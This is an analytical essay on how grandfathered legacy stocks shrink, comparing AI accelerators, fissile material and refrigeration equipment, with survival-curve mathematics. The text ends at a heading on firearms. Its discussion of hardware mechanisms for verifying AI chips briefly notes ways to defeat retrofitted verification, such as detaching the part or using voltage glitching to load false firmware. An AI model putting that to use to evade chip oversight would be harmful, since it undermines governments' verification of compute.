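# How the Lifespan of Controlled Items Determines How Long Legacy Stocks Matter, from Plutonium to AI Chips

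## What legacy stocks are and why their lifetime matters

Many restrictions on a technology apply only to items made after a certain date. Older items, called the legacy stock, remain legal to use, so the restriction takes full effect only once they have broken, been scrapped or become too small a share of the total to matter. This takes a few years for some technologies, but for plutonium it takes longer than any government has lasted. The useful life of the legacy stock largely determines how much an exemption weakens the restriction, because until those items wear out, their owners can keep doing what lawmakers wanted to stop.

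This has become a practical question for AI because several groups of researchers have proposed building security hardware into AI chips so that a government could check where a chip is or what its owner does with it. The chips already in data centres do not have that hardware, at least not in its strong form. One option is to exempt them and wait, and how well that works depends on how soon old chips stop mattering. Governments have faced the same choice with fissile material, firearms and refrigeration equipment.

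### The basic terms

Suppose a government requires every refrigerator made from 1 January 2030 to use a coolant that does little harm to the climate. That day is the control date, the day from which newly made items must comply. A refrigerator made from then on with the right coolant is a compliant item. The refrigerators with the wrong coolant that exist on that day, in kitchens or warehouses, are the legacy stock. If the law lets people keep using them, it grandfathers them.

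The old refrigerators then disappear slowly. If five in every hundred survivors break down, are thrown away or get lost in a given year, the attrition rate is 5 per cent. A refrigerator can also lose its usefulness through obsolescence, which means that it still works but better ones exist. For example, newer models may use half the electricity, so the old one starts to look like a waste of money even though it cools as well as it ever did.

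Now suppose the refrigerator belongs to a landlord, who keeps it in a furnished flat. It earns a little because tenants pay more for a flat that has one. It also costs money for electricity and repairs, and a better appliance in the same space might bring in more rent. Its economic life lasts as long as it earns more than it costs, counting that forgone rent as a cost, so it can be worth replacing years before it breaks.

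Book life is the number of years over which an owner spreads the cost of an item in its accounts. A landlord who pays $1,000 for a refrigerator and gives it a book life of five years records a cost of $200 a year, then nothing after the fifth year, even if the refrigerator still works. The number reflects what the owner expects, or prefers to report, and people argue about it. Fortune (2025) reported one estimate that the largest technology companies would understate the depreciation of their equipment by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and a note from the research firm Alpine Macro that called such fears overstated, but neither was about when chips break.

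Old refrigerators can also stop mattering because households buy many new ones, which makes the old ones a small part of the total even if they all keep running. The legacy share, which is the legacy stock's capacity as a fraction of all capacity in use, can therefore fall fast while the stock itself hardly shrinks.

### What a hardware-enabled mechanism would do

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip for training or running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. AI chips attract regulators because each one is a physical object with one location and one owner at a time, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them round the world. There are also few of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than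 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023.

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or on a chip that lets someone verify or limit where the chip is or how its owner uses it. O'Gara and colleagues describe several. One would report how much computation went into training a model, in a form outsiders could trust. Another would show how many chips an owner had wired together, since the largest training runs need many chips with fast links between them. Location verification would give evidence that an exported chip was still where its buyer had promised to keep it. Under offline licensing, a chip would work only while it held a valid cryptographic licence.

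*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design. Each AI chip would be sealed in an enclosure with a second, smaller processor, which would monitor everything that goes into and out of the chip and could verify claims about it or enforce rules on it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also permanently disable the chip by burning out microscopic fuses. The smaller processor might require an update about every three months and block the chip if none arrived.

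Chips already sold lack such a mechanism because it has to be built in at the factory. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, write that hardware on the chip itself or on its circuit board gives the best security, and that nobody can add it to an existing chip. They guess that manufacturers would need one to four years to work it into all the leading designs. According to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, today's chips already had some of the necessary parts, such as protected areas that can prove to an outsider which software is running. They mostly lacked protection against a well-resourced owner with physical access to the chip.

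Weaker mechanisms can be added to old chips. For location verification, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that the hardware for this is already there, so Nvidia would only have to issue new firmware, the low-level software that runs on the device. Petrie and Aarne also consider retrofits, such as swapping a server's network card for one that does the checking. They acknowledge that these measures are less secure. An attacker can detach a retrofitted part more easily than one inside the chip, and can sometimes get false firmware past the chip's signature check by disturbing the voltage at the right moment.

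The size of the legacy stock therefore depends on what the rule requires. A treaty that required sealed, tamper-proof hardware would turn practically every AI chip sold so far into legacy stock. The American proposals of 2026 would require much less. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the Chip Security Act offered in the House of Representatives, would require a security mechanism on AI chips when they are exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. It does not direct the government to require location verification that needs physical changes to a chip, and it counts periodic on-site audits as a mechanism. Many older chips could meet such a rule. The amendment does not cover chips inside the United States, whatever their age. According to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, the Act was still a proposal at the end of October 2026.

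### Four lifespans that measure different things

People who compare controlled items usually give figures of roughly the following kind.

| Item | Lifespan usually given | What the figure mostly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) | Indefinite | Radioactive decay |
| Firearms | Decades | Wear, corrosion and loss |
| Refrigeration equipment | Years to decades | Breakdown and scrapping |
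| AI accelerators | A few years | How long owners find a chip worth using for demanding work |

The figures in the middle column make AI chips look like by far the easiest case, but the right-hand column shows that they measure different kinds of lifetime. The first three are mostly physical. Half of any quantity of plutonium-239 remains after some 24,000 years, regardless of its value. The figure for accelerators is economic, and some versions of it measure something narrower still.

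The best-documented measure of how long AI chips are used to train frontier models comes from the research group Epoch AI. It defines a chip design's frontier lifespan as the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, where a frontier model is one of the ten largest by training computation when it appears. Among the five designs from Nvidia's V100 onward whose frontier use seemed to be over, the median lifespan was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. The sample is small, and the method excludes any design that has trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, so a chip with an unusually long frontier lifespan would not be counted until its frontier use had ended.

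More importantly, a chip still exists after its last frontier training run, and it may go on training other models. When Epoch AI expanded its count from frontier models to a larger set of notable models, the median lifespan for recent chip designs fell to 2.1 years because the larger set included chips that few developers ever used. But the longest-lived design was still training notable models 6.5 years after its release. The count excludes work other than training.

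Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's installed computing power show that a stock can lose most of its importance while most of it still exists. The Volta generation, which includes the V100, provided 95 per cent of that power in the third quarter of 2020 and 2 per cent at the end of 2024. Over the same period, Volta's own capacity fell by only about a quarter from its peak, so nearly all of the decline in its share came from the arrival of newer chips.

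A fair comparison of firearms and chips would use the same kind of lifetime for both. One could measure firearms the way people measure chips, by how long a rifle remains the standard weapon of a leading army, which is shorter than the time the steel lasts. One could also measure chips the way people measure firearms, by how long they work with maintenance, which depends on failure rates, not on rental prices or book lives. The right measure depends on the purpose of the restriction. A chip that nobody would use for the largest training runs no longer matters if the aim is to monitor those runs, but it matters for as long as it works if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability away from a small group.

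### The claim under test

Exempting existing AI chips from a restriction makes it less effective for as long as those chips remain useful. The claim is that AI chips become obsolete so fast that this loss of effectiveness is small, and far smaller than from grandfathering earlier technologies.

Older AI chips can lose their importance without any government collecting them. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew by about 2.3 times a year from 2019 to late 2024. At that pace, an older generation falls below half of the total around four years after its introduction. Drawing on Epoch's work, Petrie and Aarne estimate that a generation stops being useful for frontier development within 2.7 to 3.9 years of its successor going on sale. They add one to four years for redesign, and so estimate that chips with the mechanism would displace those without it at the frontier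 3.7 to 7.9 years after serious work begins. This may be too long, because the ends of the 2.7-to-3.9-year range match Epoch's median frontier lifespans for all designs and for recent ones, and Epoch counts from the old chip's release, which comes before its successor's launch.

The alternatives are also unattractive. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an essay that surveys the options, notes that scrapping every existing chip would be very expensive. The cheapest option it lists is to stop developing chips without the mechanism and wait until the old ones are uncompetitive. In the meantime, exempt chips could be counted through a kind of census that would not work for firearms. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes one and predicts that it would fairly easily reach very high coverage, because a small number of multinational companies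 hold the great majority of the chips in a limited number of large data centres.

The essay that calls waiting the cheapest option also says it would be very slow unless governments combined it with something else. Alpine Macro's analysts argued, in a note that Fortune reported, that software can make Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first. They also argued that demand for inference, the running of finished models to answer users, keeps older chips in use because a larger number of them can often replace the newest. The analysts meant this as good news for investors, but it also suggests that exempt chips are less likely to fall out of use on their own.

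Growth in supply may not last either. Petrie and Aarne say their estimate would lengthen if growth slowed, and they doubt it can continue much past 2030, when AI would start to use a significant fraction of electricity production. Growth before the control date also makes the regulator's problem larger, because every chip sold before then joins the legacy stock. If installed computing power kept growing 2.3-fold each year, a redesign that took one year would leave 2.3 times as much capacity to exempt as there is today, and one that took four years would leave about 28 times as much. The legacy share might then still fall as quickly as the optimists expect, but the legacy stock would be far larger to begin with.

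The deepest disagreement is over whether the share is the right thing to watch. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same AI capability from less computation, so a fixed stock of old chips can do more each year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* replies that these advances also help whoever has the most computing power, so those actors will stay ahead and can use their lead to build defences against what weaker models make possible. On that view, it is enough to govern the frontier as it moves, and old chips stop mattering once they fall behind it. The reply works for dangers that a stronger defender can contain, but it is less reassuring when an attacker needs to reach some fixed level of capability only once, before the defence is ready. Petrie and colleagues concede that some motivated actors will always have access to concentrations of computing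 power that lack the mechanism and have escaped other oversight, and that conventional intelligence work would have to find them. If such an actor wants one particular result, it can also keep running old chips long after they stop earning enough to cover their electricity.

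## How to calculate how long a legacy stock matters

How long an exemption will matter depends on how many exempt items still work in each later year and how useful they are by then. The arithmetic is short. The main difficulty is choosing which quantity to calculate, because a stock can look harmless on one measure and dangerous on another.

### Counting the survivors

The number of items left t years after the control date is

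N(t) = N₀ × S(t)

where N₀ is the number that existed on that date and S(t) is the survival curve, the share of them still working after t years. The simplest curve assumes that a survivor runs the same risk of failing or disappearing every year. If the attrition rate is a constant d, then

S(t) = e^(−dt)

where e is about 2.718. The half-life, the time until half the stock has gone, is ln 2 / d, or roughly 0.69 divided by d. At an attrition rate of 1 per cent a year, half the stock is gone after 69 years. At 5 per cent it takes 14 years, and at 20 per cent three and a half. The number never quite reaches zero, because each year removes a share of what is left. At 1 per cent a year, 37 items in every hundred still work after a century.

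Strictly, d is a continuous rate. Losses happen throughout the year, and the rate applies to a shrinking stock, so a continuous rate of 20 per cent removes 18 per cent of the stock in a year. At low rates the difference is too small to matter.

### Adding obsolescence

Suppose obsolescence also makes each survivor less useful, at a rate w, so that after t years it is worth e^(−wt) of what it was worth on the control date. The useful capacity of the whole stock is then N₀ × e^(−(d + w)t). Adding this up over all future years gives the total legacy service:

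N₀ / (d + w)

The result is in unit-years, where one unit-year is the service of one item at its original usefulness for one year.

With attrition of 1 per cent a year and no obsolescence, each item provides 1/0.01, or 100, unit-years of service. If it also loses 20 per cent of its usefulness a year, it provides 1/0.21, or about 4.8. Obsolescence cuts the total service by 95 per cent, although the items last just as long. After 20 years, 82 per cent of them still work, but together they provide 1.5 per cent of the stock's original usefulness.

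Once obsolescence is this fast, durability hardly affects the total. Items that never failed would give 5 unit-years each, and items that failed at 5 per cent a year would give 4. Half of the service also falls in the first 3.3 years, compared with the first 69 years without obsolescence.

The argument that old AI chips can be exempted with little risk rests mainly on this calculation. The result depends almost entirely on w, and w depends on who is judging the usefulness. A forty-year-old rifle that is obsolete to an army may still be adequate for a robber. If an item can do as much harm in year twenty as in year one, the regulator should set w to zero, however quickly the owner's accounts depreciate it.

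A single depreciation rate can hide the difference between breakdown and obsolescence. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, assumes that computing hardware depreciates at a constant rate of around 30 per cent a year from both causes combined. That is a reasonable shortcut in a model of investment, but a regulator cannot tell from it how many chips still work. At 30 per cent a year, 5 per cent of the capacity remains after ten years. If breakdowns accounted for 5 of the 30 percentage points, 61 per cent of the chips would still work by then, compared with 8 per cent if breakdowns accounted for 25.

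### The legacy share

To calculate how fast new production shrinks the legacy share, it is easier to count in whole years, so let d now be the fraction of survivors lost each year. Suppose that everything in use on the control date is legacy, that total capacity multiplies by G each year, and that all additions comply. After t years the legacy share is

(1 − d)^t / G^t

In a mature market, where total capacity grows by 3 per cent a year, how quickly a legacy stock's share of capacity falls depends mainly on attrition. The share falls to 1 per cent after 116 years if the stock loses 1 per cent a year, and after 18 years if it loses 20 per cent. If total capacity doubles every year, the same attrition rates give six and a half years and five years. Growth then largely determines the timing, and the twentyfold difference in attrition changes it by only a year and a half.

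The formula's accuracy depends on all new capacity complying with the rule. If 3 per cent of the capacity added each year is non-compliant, through smuggling for example, the non-compliant share of the total settles at 3 per cent, however fast the total grows.

### Why a constant rate misleads

Real items seldom fail at the same rate every year. Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* divides the life of a semiconductor part into a period of early failures, a useful life, and a period of wear-out. The failure rate starts high, falls to a flat stretch, and then climbs again, so engineers call its graph a bathtub curve. A constant attrition rate describes only the useful life, when the curve is flat.

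The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for government statisticians who estimate how much equipment a country has, rejects as implausible the opposite extreme, in which every item expires at the same age. Owners overwork some machines and neglect others, accidents destroy a few, and some last years beyond the average. The manual also rejects a straight-line decline, since owners rarely discard things in the first years after buying them.

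A more flexible curve comes from Weibull (1951), in *A Statistical Distribution Function of Wide Applicability*. He started from a chain, which fails as soon as any one link fails. The chance that a chain of n links holds is therefore the chance for a single link raised to the power n. Weibull pointed out that the same logic covers light bulbs and people, since to be alive is to have escaped many separate causes of death. He then chose the simplest function he could find that fits this pattern. In the OECD's notation, leaving out a term for a minimum life, the survival curve is

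S(t) = e^(−(λt)^α)

where λ sets the timescale and α the shape. If α is 1, this is the constant-rate curve again. If α is below 1, the risk falls with age, as it does when faulty items fail early and leave the sound ones behind. If α is above 1, the risk rises with age, as it does with wear.

The table compares four stocks whose items all last ten years on average.

| Percentage still working | Fixed life of 10 years | Weibull, α = 2 (wear-out) | Constant rate | Weibull, α = 0.5 (early failures) |
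|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | 100 | 82 | 61 | 37 |
| After 9 years | 100 | 53 | 41 | 26 |
| After 15 years | 0 | 17 | 22 | 18 |
| After 20 years | 0 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| After 30 years | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | 9 |

An average lifetime alone is therefore of little use to a regulator. A stock with a ten-year average could be intact after nine years and gone after eleven, or it could lose most of its items in the first five years and still have 9 per cent of them after thirty.

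Without obsolescence, all four stocks deliver the same total service, ten unit-years per item, because the area under a survival curve equals the average life. With obsolescence of 20 per cent a year, the fixed-life stock delivers 4.3 unit-years per item, the wear-out stock 3.9, the constant-rate stock 3.3 and the early-failure stock 2.3. Obsolescence makes items more useful in their early years than later, so a stock that loses fewer items early delivers more service.

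Wear-out seems to be the more common pattern for industrial equipment. In the 1920s and 1930s the American engineer Robley Winfrey collected retirement records for 176 groups of assets, including railway sleepers, waterworks boilers and more than 6,000 Model T Fords. According to the OECD, over half of the groups had rather peaked curves, with most retirements occurring at similar ages. Dutch statisticians fitted Weibull curves to surveys of discarded equipment. For computers, they found average lives of very roughly 3 to 14 years and values of α from 1.14 to 2.84. Because α was always above 1, the risk of discard rose with age, though owners discard many computers that still work.

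Weibull doubted that it made sense to speak of a correct curve, and one of his examples shows that a single curve may not fit all the data. His formula fitted the number of stress cycles that 235 steel specimens withstood only after he split them into groups of 165 and 70, probably because the material was of two different kinds. A legacy stock can also be mixed. If half of it disappears at 30 per cent a year and the other half at 3 per cent, the average rate at the start is 16.5 per cent. Applying that rate throughout would leave 19 per cent of the stock after ten years, but 40 per cent would actually remain, nearly all of it the durable kind.

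The ages of the items on the control date also matter, unless attrition is constant, in which case an old item is no more likely to fail than a new one. Suppose every item lasts exactly ten years. If sales had been steady before the rule, half the stock would be gone five years after it. If sales had doubled every year, most of the stock would be nearly new on the control date, and 97 per cent would still be working five years later. Fast growth before a rule therefore produces a stock that is young as well as large, and nearly all of its items later wear out within a few years of one another.

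Good data on how long equipment lasts are scarce. The OECD warns that countries copy one another's estimates, so the figures appear to agree even though few countries have investigated. It also counts exported equipment as retired, which suits national statistics but is a problem for regulators because the equipment keeps working elsewhere. When Statistics Canada halved the lifetimes it assumed for manufacturing equipment, its estimate of the stock fell by up to 50 per cent, and when it raised them by half, the estimate rose by up to 40 per cent. Errors of that size would make a count of surviving items useless, but they would barely change a legacy share that was falling mainly because total capacity doubled each year.

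### Depreciation in capital theory

Economists faced the same problem long before anyone proposed to exempt AI chips. To explain growth, they needed to know how much productive equipment an economy had, but they could usually observe only what firms bought each year, so they had to guess how much of each year's purchases was still in use.

Hulten (1991), in *The Measurement of Capital*, sets out the main guesses about how an asset's efficiency changes with age. One is the "one-hoss shay", an asset that works as well as new until it fails completely. The name comes from a comic poem by Oliver Wendell Holmes about a horse-drawn carriage that runs for exactly a hundred years and then collapses all at once. Hulten suggests that "light bulb" would be as good a name. If such an asset lasts T years, its efficiency relative to a new one is 1 until age T and 0 afterwards.

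The main alternative is geometric depreciation, in which an asset loses a constant fraction δ of its remaining efficiency every year, leaving (1 − δ)^t at age t. Economists like it because the arithmetic is easy, and Hulten notes that studies of second-hand prices give it some support. But it looks odd as a description of a single machine, which at 10 per cent a year would lose 34 per cent of its capacity in its first four years and never go out of service. Hulten gives the example of a chair, which does the same job at twenty years old as it did at one.

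Hulten argues that both descriptions can be true at once. If a firm buys a hundred identical machines and each works perfectly until it fails, but they fail at different ages, the group's capacity declines gradually, and can do so geometrically. He warns that assuming the group follows the same pattern as each machine may be a fallacy of composition. A paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Implications of Geometric Cohort Depreciation for Service-Life Distributions*, works backwards, splitting a group's geometric decline into individual items that decline in other ways and last for different lengths of time.

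A stock at half its original capacity might consist of all the original items working half as well, or half of them working as well as ever. The distinction matters to a regulator because in the second case each surviving item can still do everything it could do on the control date.

Prices are a poor guide to which case applies. The OECD gives the example of an asset that lasts eight years and whose output falls by the same amount each year. After four years it produces half as much as a new one but sells for only 29 per cent of the price, because the buyer gets only four more years of declining output. The gap is wider for a one-hoss shay. With one year left of a ten-year life, it works like new but sells for about a tenth of the price of a new one, ignoring interest. Better models push the price of old ones down further without changing what the old ones can do. A collapse in resale value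 is therefore weak evidence that an item has become harmless.

All these patterns also treat the decline as independent of what owners do. Hulten, following the economists Feldstein and Rothschild, objects that owners can retire equipment when conditions change, that maintenance prolongs its life, and that heavy use shortens it. He calls the contrary assumptions "rather dubious". They are especially doubtful for a legacy stock, because a restriction on new items may lead owners to keep the old ones working longer.

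### Three measures that can disagree

The formulas give three different ways to measure the importance of a legacy stock, and which one is right depends on the harm.

Surviving capacity is the natural measure when each item adds its own harm. An old refrigerator that leaks does the same damage however many clean ones are in use. The total legacy service also suits this kind of harm, provided that w reflects a real decline in the damage each item does.

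If the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, the legacy stock's share of the total is a better guide. A government that wants to monitor most of the computing power available for the largest AI training runs can tolerate an exempt stock that has shrunk to 1 per cent of the total.

Some harms need only a certain amount of capacity, once. Enough plutonium for a bomb is still enough if the rest of the world's stock grows tenfold. Here the test is whether an owner can cross a fixed danger threshold. If someone holds H units and the harmful act needs R, constant attrition takes the holding below the threshold after

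ln(H / R) / d

years. The logarithm makes attrition a weak protection. A holding a hundred times larger than necessary stays above the threshold for 92 years at an attrition rate of 5 per cent, and for 23 years even at 20 per cent.

For computers, the threshold moves as software improves. In *GATE*, hardware improvements raise the capacity of new chips only, while software improvements raise the capacity of every chip already in use. If the computation needed for a task falls at a rate s, an old stock's ability to do that task changes at a rate of s − d. When s is larger than d, the stock becomes better able to do the task even as it loses items.

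An invented example shows how much the three measures can differ. A legacy stock of 1,000 units loses 5 per cent of its remaining units each year, while total capacity doubles every year. At the control date, a dangerous task would need 5,000 units running for a year, and that requirement halves every two years.

| Years after the control date | Units surviving | Legacy share | Units the task needs | Can the legacy stock do it? |
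|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 5,000 | No |
| 5 | 774 | 2.4% | 884 | No |
| 10 | 599 | 0.06% | 156 | Yes |

The stock could not do the dangerous task when the rule began, but it can from about halfway through the sixth year. Neither the number of surviving machines nor the legacy share reflects this change. After ten years, the number has fallen by 40 per cent and the share is almost zero. The example overstates the attacker's capability in one respect, because it treats the whole stock as if it had a single owner. If a hundred owners held equal parts, none of them could do the task within a year even ten years after the rule began, though an owner could make up for some of the shortage by running its machines for longer.

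The legacy share can also overstate how long a stock matters. If a government bans a technology outright and nobody makes a compliant version, the share stays at 100 per cent until the last item breaks, even if the few remaining items have for years been too scattered and worn to threaten anyone.

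## Fissile material and firearms, which last for decades or longer

Among controlled items, legacy stocks of fissile material and firearms shrink the most slowly. Physicists know plutonium's attrition rate precisely, and it is almost zero. The rate for guns is much less certain, but the published estimates are all low.

### Radioactive decay

The two main bomb materials are plutonium-239 and uranium-235. The number identifies the isotope, a version of an element with a particular atomic weight. Every atom of an isotope has the same chance of decaying in any given year, however old it is. The constant-rate survival curve, which only approximates how long machines last, is therefore exact for these materials.

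| Isotope | Role in a weapon | Half-life | Lost in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | Explosive material | About 700 million years | 0.000005% |
| Plutonium-239 | Explosive material | About 24,100 years | 0.14% |
| Plutonium-241 | Minor ingredient of weapons plutonium | 14.4 years | 91% |
| Tritium | Gas that strengthens the explosion | 12.3 years | 94% |

In 50 years, a tonne of plutonium-239 loses about 1.4 kilograms to radioactive decay, and a tonne of uranium-235 loses about a twentieth of a gram. The decayed plutonium becomes uranium-235, which is still of some use to a bomb-maker.

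Plutonium-241 decays much faster than plutonium-239, but there is little of it. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) puts its share of the plutonium alloy in American weapons at about 0.5 per cent. Plutonium-241 turns into americium-241, which is less likely to split when a neutron hits it. Over 50 years, this removes about three times as much plutonium from the metal as the decay of plutonium-239, but together they remove less than 1 per cent of the plutonium.

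### Tritium, the part that runs out

Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen. A modern warhead stores a little tritium gas in a replaceable reservoir outside the plutonium core and injects it into the core when the warhead is used. As the core explodes, the gas undergoes fusion and releases neutrons that split more of the plutonium. Tritium decays by 5.5 per cent a year, according to GAO, the US congressional auditor, so the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, has to keep replacing it. NNSA (2026) explains this in announcing a record 13 extractions of new tritium in nine months.

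A country that stopped making tritium would slowly lose the ability to keep its warheads working as designed, even though their plutonium would hardly change. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2000), the United States had produced no tritium since 1988, when it shut down its last production reactor. Its remaining warheads kept working because it was dismantling many others and could reuse their tritium. GAO's *Nuclear Materials* estimated that this recovered tritium, together with a five-year reserve, would meet the need until 2012. By then about three-quarters of the tritium that existed in 1988 would have decayed, so the supply could last that long only for a much smaller arsenal.

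Controlling a short-lived ingredient can therefore limit the usefulness of a long-lived stock, but only if the owner needs that ingredient. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki used plutonium and no tritium. A state that ran out of tritium would have weaker or less reliable warheads, but it would still have as much bomb material as before.

NNSA says that a warhead's high explosives and organic materials also age, and that its metal corrodes. The agency replaces faulty parts during refurbishment. The plutonium core is the hardest part to replace, because the United States has had little capacity to make new cores since its main factory, Rocky Flats in Colorado, stopped production in 1989.

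### How long a plutonium core keeps working

A pit is the core of a warhead's first stage, which has to explode strongly enough to set off the second. The concern about old pits is that radiation damages the metal from within long before a noticeable amount of it has decayed.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Plutonium at 150 Years* (2012) describes how plutonium damages itself as it decays. A decaying plutonium atom emits a helium nucleus, and the uranium atom left behind recoils and knocks thousands of plutonium atoms out of position. Each atom is displaced on average once every ten years. About 90 per cent of the displaced atoms return to a normal position within a fraction of a second. The rest leave defects, while the helium collects in tiny bubbles. Other irradiated metals have suddenly swollen with internal voids after years of such damage, and a swollen pit might not work.

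In 1997 the US government asked the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories to find out how serious this was. Researchers tested metal from pits that were 15 to 44 years old. To simulate older metal, they made an alloy with 7.5 per cent plutonium-238, whose half-life is 87 years, so that radiation damage built up 16 times as fast. They also kept these samples warmer than normal to speed up the self-repair. By 2006 the fast-ageing metal had reached the equivalent of 65 years without significant changes in density or strength, and the laboratories put the minimum lifetime of a pit at 85 years or more.

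By 2012 the same samples had reached an equivalent age of 150 years. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found no void swelling and expected the metal to expand by only 0.25 per cent in a century. The helium bubbles stopped growing at one or two nanometres across. The metal had become stronger and more brittle.

Hemley and his colleagues in JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, had reviewed the laboratories' work before the 2006 announcement. They found that artificially and naturally aged plutonium behaved similarly, but they noted that the strength tests pulled the metal slowly at everyday temperatures and pressures. A pit implodes at enormous speed and pressure, and they considered it unclear how much could be learned about that from the slow tests.

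The laboratories also had records of past underground nuclear tests, which had used pits of various ages, and computer simulations of how a first stage would perform as its plutonium changed. They combined all this evidence by comparing two quantities. The margin, M, is how far a weapon's expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs, and U is the total uncertainty in that estimate. A pit reaches the end of its lifetime when the margin has shrunk to the size of the uncertainty. If ageing reduces the margin by a fixed amount S each year and the uncertainty stays the same, the lifetime is

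T = (M₀ − U₀) / S

where M₀ and U₀ are the values for a new pit. Suppose that the margin is 30 units, the uncertainty is 10, and ageing removes 0.2 units a year. The lifetime is then 100 years. If better experiments halve the uncertainty, it becomes 125 years, although nothing about the metal has changed.

A pit's official lifetime is therefore more like a guarantee period than an age at which the pit breaks. Hemley and colleagues concluded that most types of first stage had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years as far as plutonium ageing was concerned, and that the laboratories had ways to extend the others. They calculated that lifetimes would run from several hundred years to over a thousand if radioactive decay were the only ageing process. An owner with lower standards than the American military could keep using a pit after its guarantee ran out, or could melt it down and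 cast a new one, since practically all of the plutonium would remain.

### The dispute over new pits

The studies have not settled whether the United States should hurry to make new pits. Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* reports that opponents use the 85-year minimum to argue that the oldest pits need no replacement before 2063. It also cites a 2008 memo in which the secretaries of energy and defence accepted a minimum life of 85 to 100 years, depending on the type of pit, but still concluded that the country must plan to replace considerable numbers of them.

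JASON revisited the question in a short 2019 letter, which NNSA (2020) sent to Congress. JASON reported no impending problems but criticised the laboratories for giving too little priority to ageing research over the previous decade. It urged the government to restart pit manufacturing as quickly as possible, because rebuilding the factories would take so long that the stockpile would contain some 80-year-old pits even in the best case. Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* (2020), objected that the letter "provides no data at all on anything" to support this call for speed.

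The latest review, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), is more informative, although the government has published only its summary. After 2010, researchers began to observe some effects of ageing in both naturally and artificially aged samples. The plutonium "appears to be aging slowly", and the changes do not cast doubt on present performance. Updated estimates for each weapon should be ready by 2030. JASON still recommends building the capacity to make pits, in case a problem appears later.

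*Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) suggests that these findings may complicate the government's case for large-scale production. Congress wants the capacity to make 80 pits a year. The larger of the two planned factories has a provisional cost estimate of $25 billion, and the agency expects to finish it between late 2031 and mid-2035. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), the new pits are really for new warheads.

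The critics have the stronger argument about the plutonium's present condition. The case for starting early depends more on how slowly factories can make new pits. Replacing 4,000 pits at 80 a year would take 50 years, so a programme that reached full speed in 2035 would finish in 2085. If it replaced the oldest pits first, the last ones replaced would date from 1989 and be 96 years old.

### How fissile stocks shrink

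For decades, governments have discussed a treaty to ban producing fissile material for weapons. If such a treaty exempted existing stocks, the exemption would be practically permanent. The estimates below are for the start of 2025 and come from *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. They cover highly enriched uranium, in which the share of uranium-235 has been raised far above its natural level, and separated plutonium, which a reprocessing plant has extracted from used reactor fuel.

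| Tonnes | In weapons or available for them | Not available for weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 1,100 | 140 | 1,240 |
| Separated plutonium | 140 | 430 | 570 |

Russia has about 88 of the 140 tonnes of plutonium available for weapons, the United States has 38.4, and Britain has 3.2. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Through decay alone, even Britain's stock would take about 200,000 years to fall below that amount.

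Owners can reduce a stock deliberately. They can down-blend highly enriched uranium, which means diluting it with uranium that contains little uranium-235, and use the result as reactor fuel. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia down-blended 500 tonnes from its weapons and sold the fuel to American power companies. That amount equals about 40 per cent of the highly enriched uranium that remains in the world today.

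Plutonium has been harder to get rid of. According to the American Nuclear Society, the United States and Russia began a joint programme in the 1990s to turn their surplus plutonium into fuel for commercial reactors, mainly because American officials feared that Russia's surplus could be stolen. Costs rose far above expectations and relations worsened, so the United States switched to diluting its plutonium and burying it in New Mexico. An executive order stopped that too in May 2025. Russia suspended its part in 2016 and formally left the agreement in October 2025.

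The panel's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) shows that the American programme disposed of only about 0.3 tonnes of plutonium as waste a year, with the total rising from 4.7 tonnes in 2022 to 5.3 tonnes in 2024. At that pace, the United States would take about 165 years to bury the 49.4 tonnes it still holds outside its available weapons stock. Radioactive decay removes about 1.4 kilograms a year from those 49.4 tonnes.

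Some of the material in the table's "not available" column could also still be used in weapons. The column covers material from civilian programmes and material that governments have promised not to use in weapons, and most of the American share is still in the form of weapon components. International inspectors or treaty partners monitor only 165 of the 430 tonnes. Researchers with the International Panel on Fissile Materials note that France has said it will, if necessary, make new warheads from the plutonium and uranium in those it dismantled in the 1990s. The US government has offered its surplus plutonium to industry. CSIS's *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI* describes Senator Ed Markey's warning that this could help nuclear weapons spread.

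### How guns leave circulation

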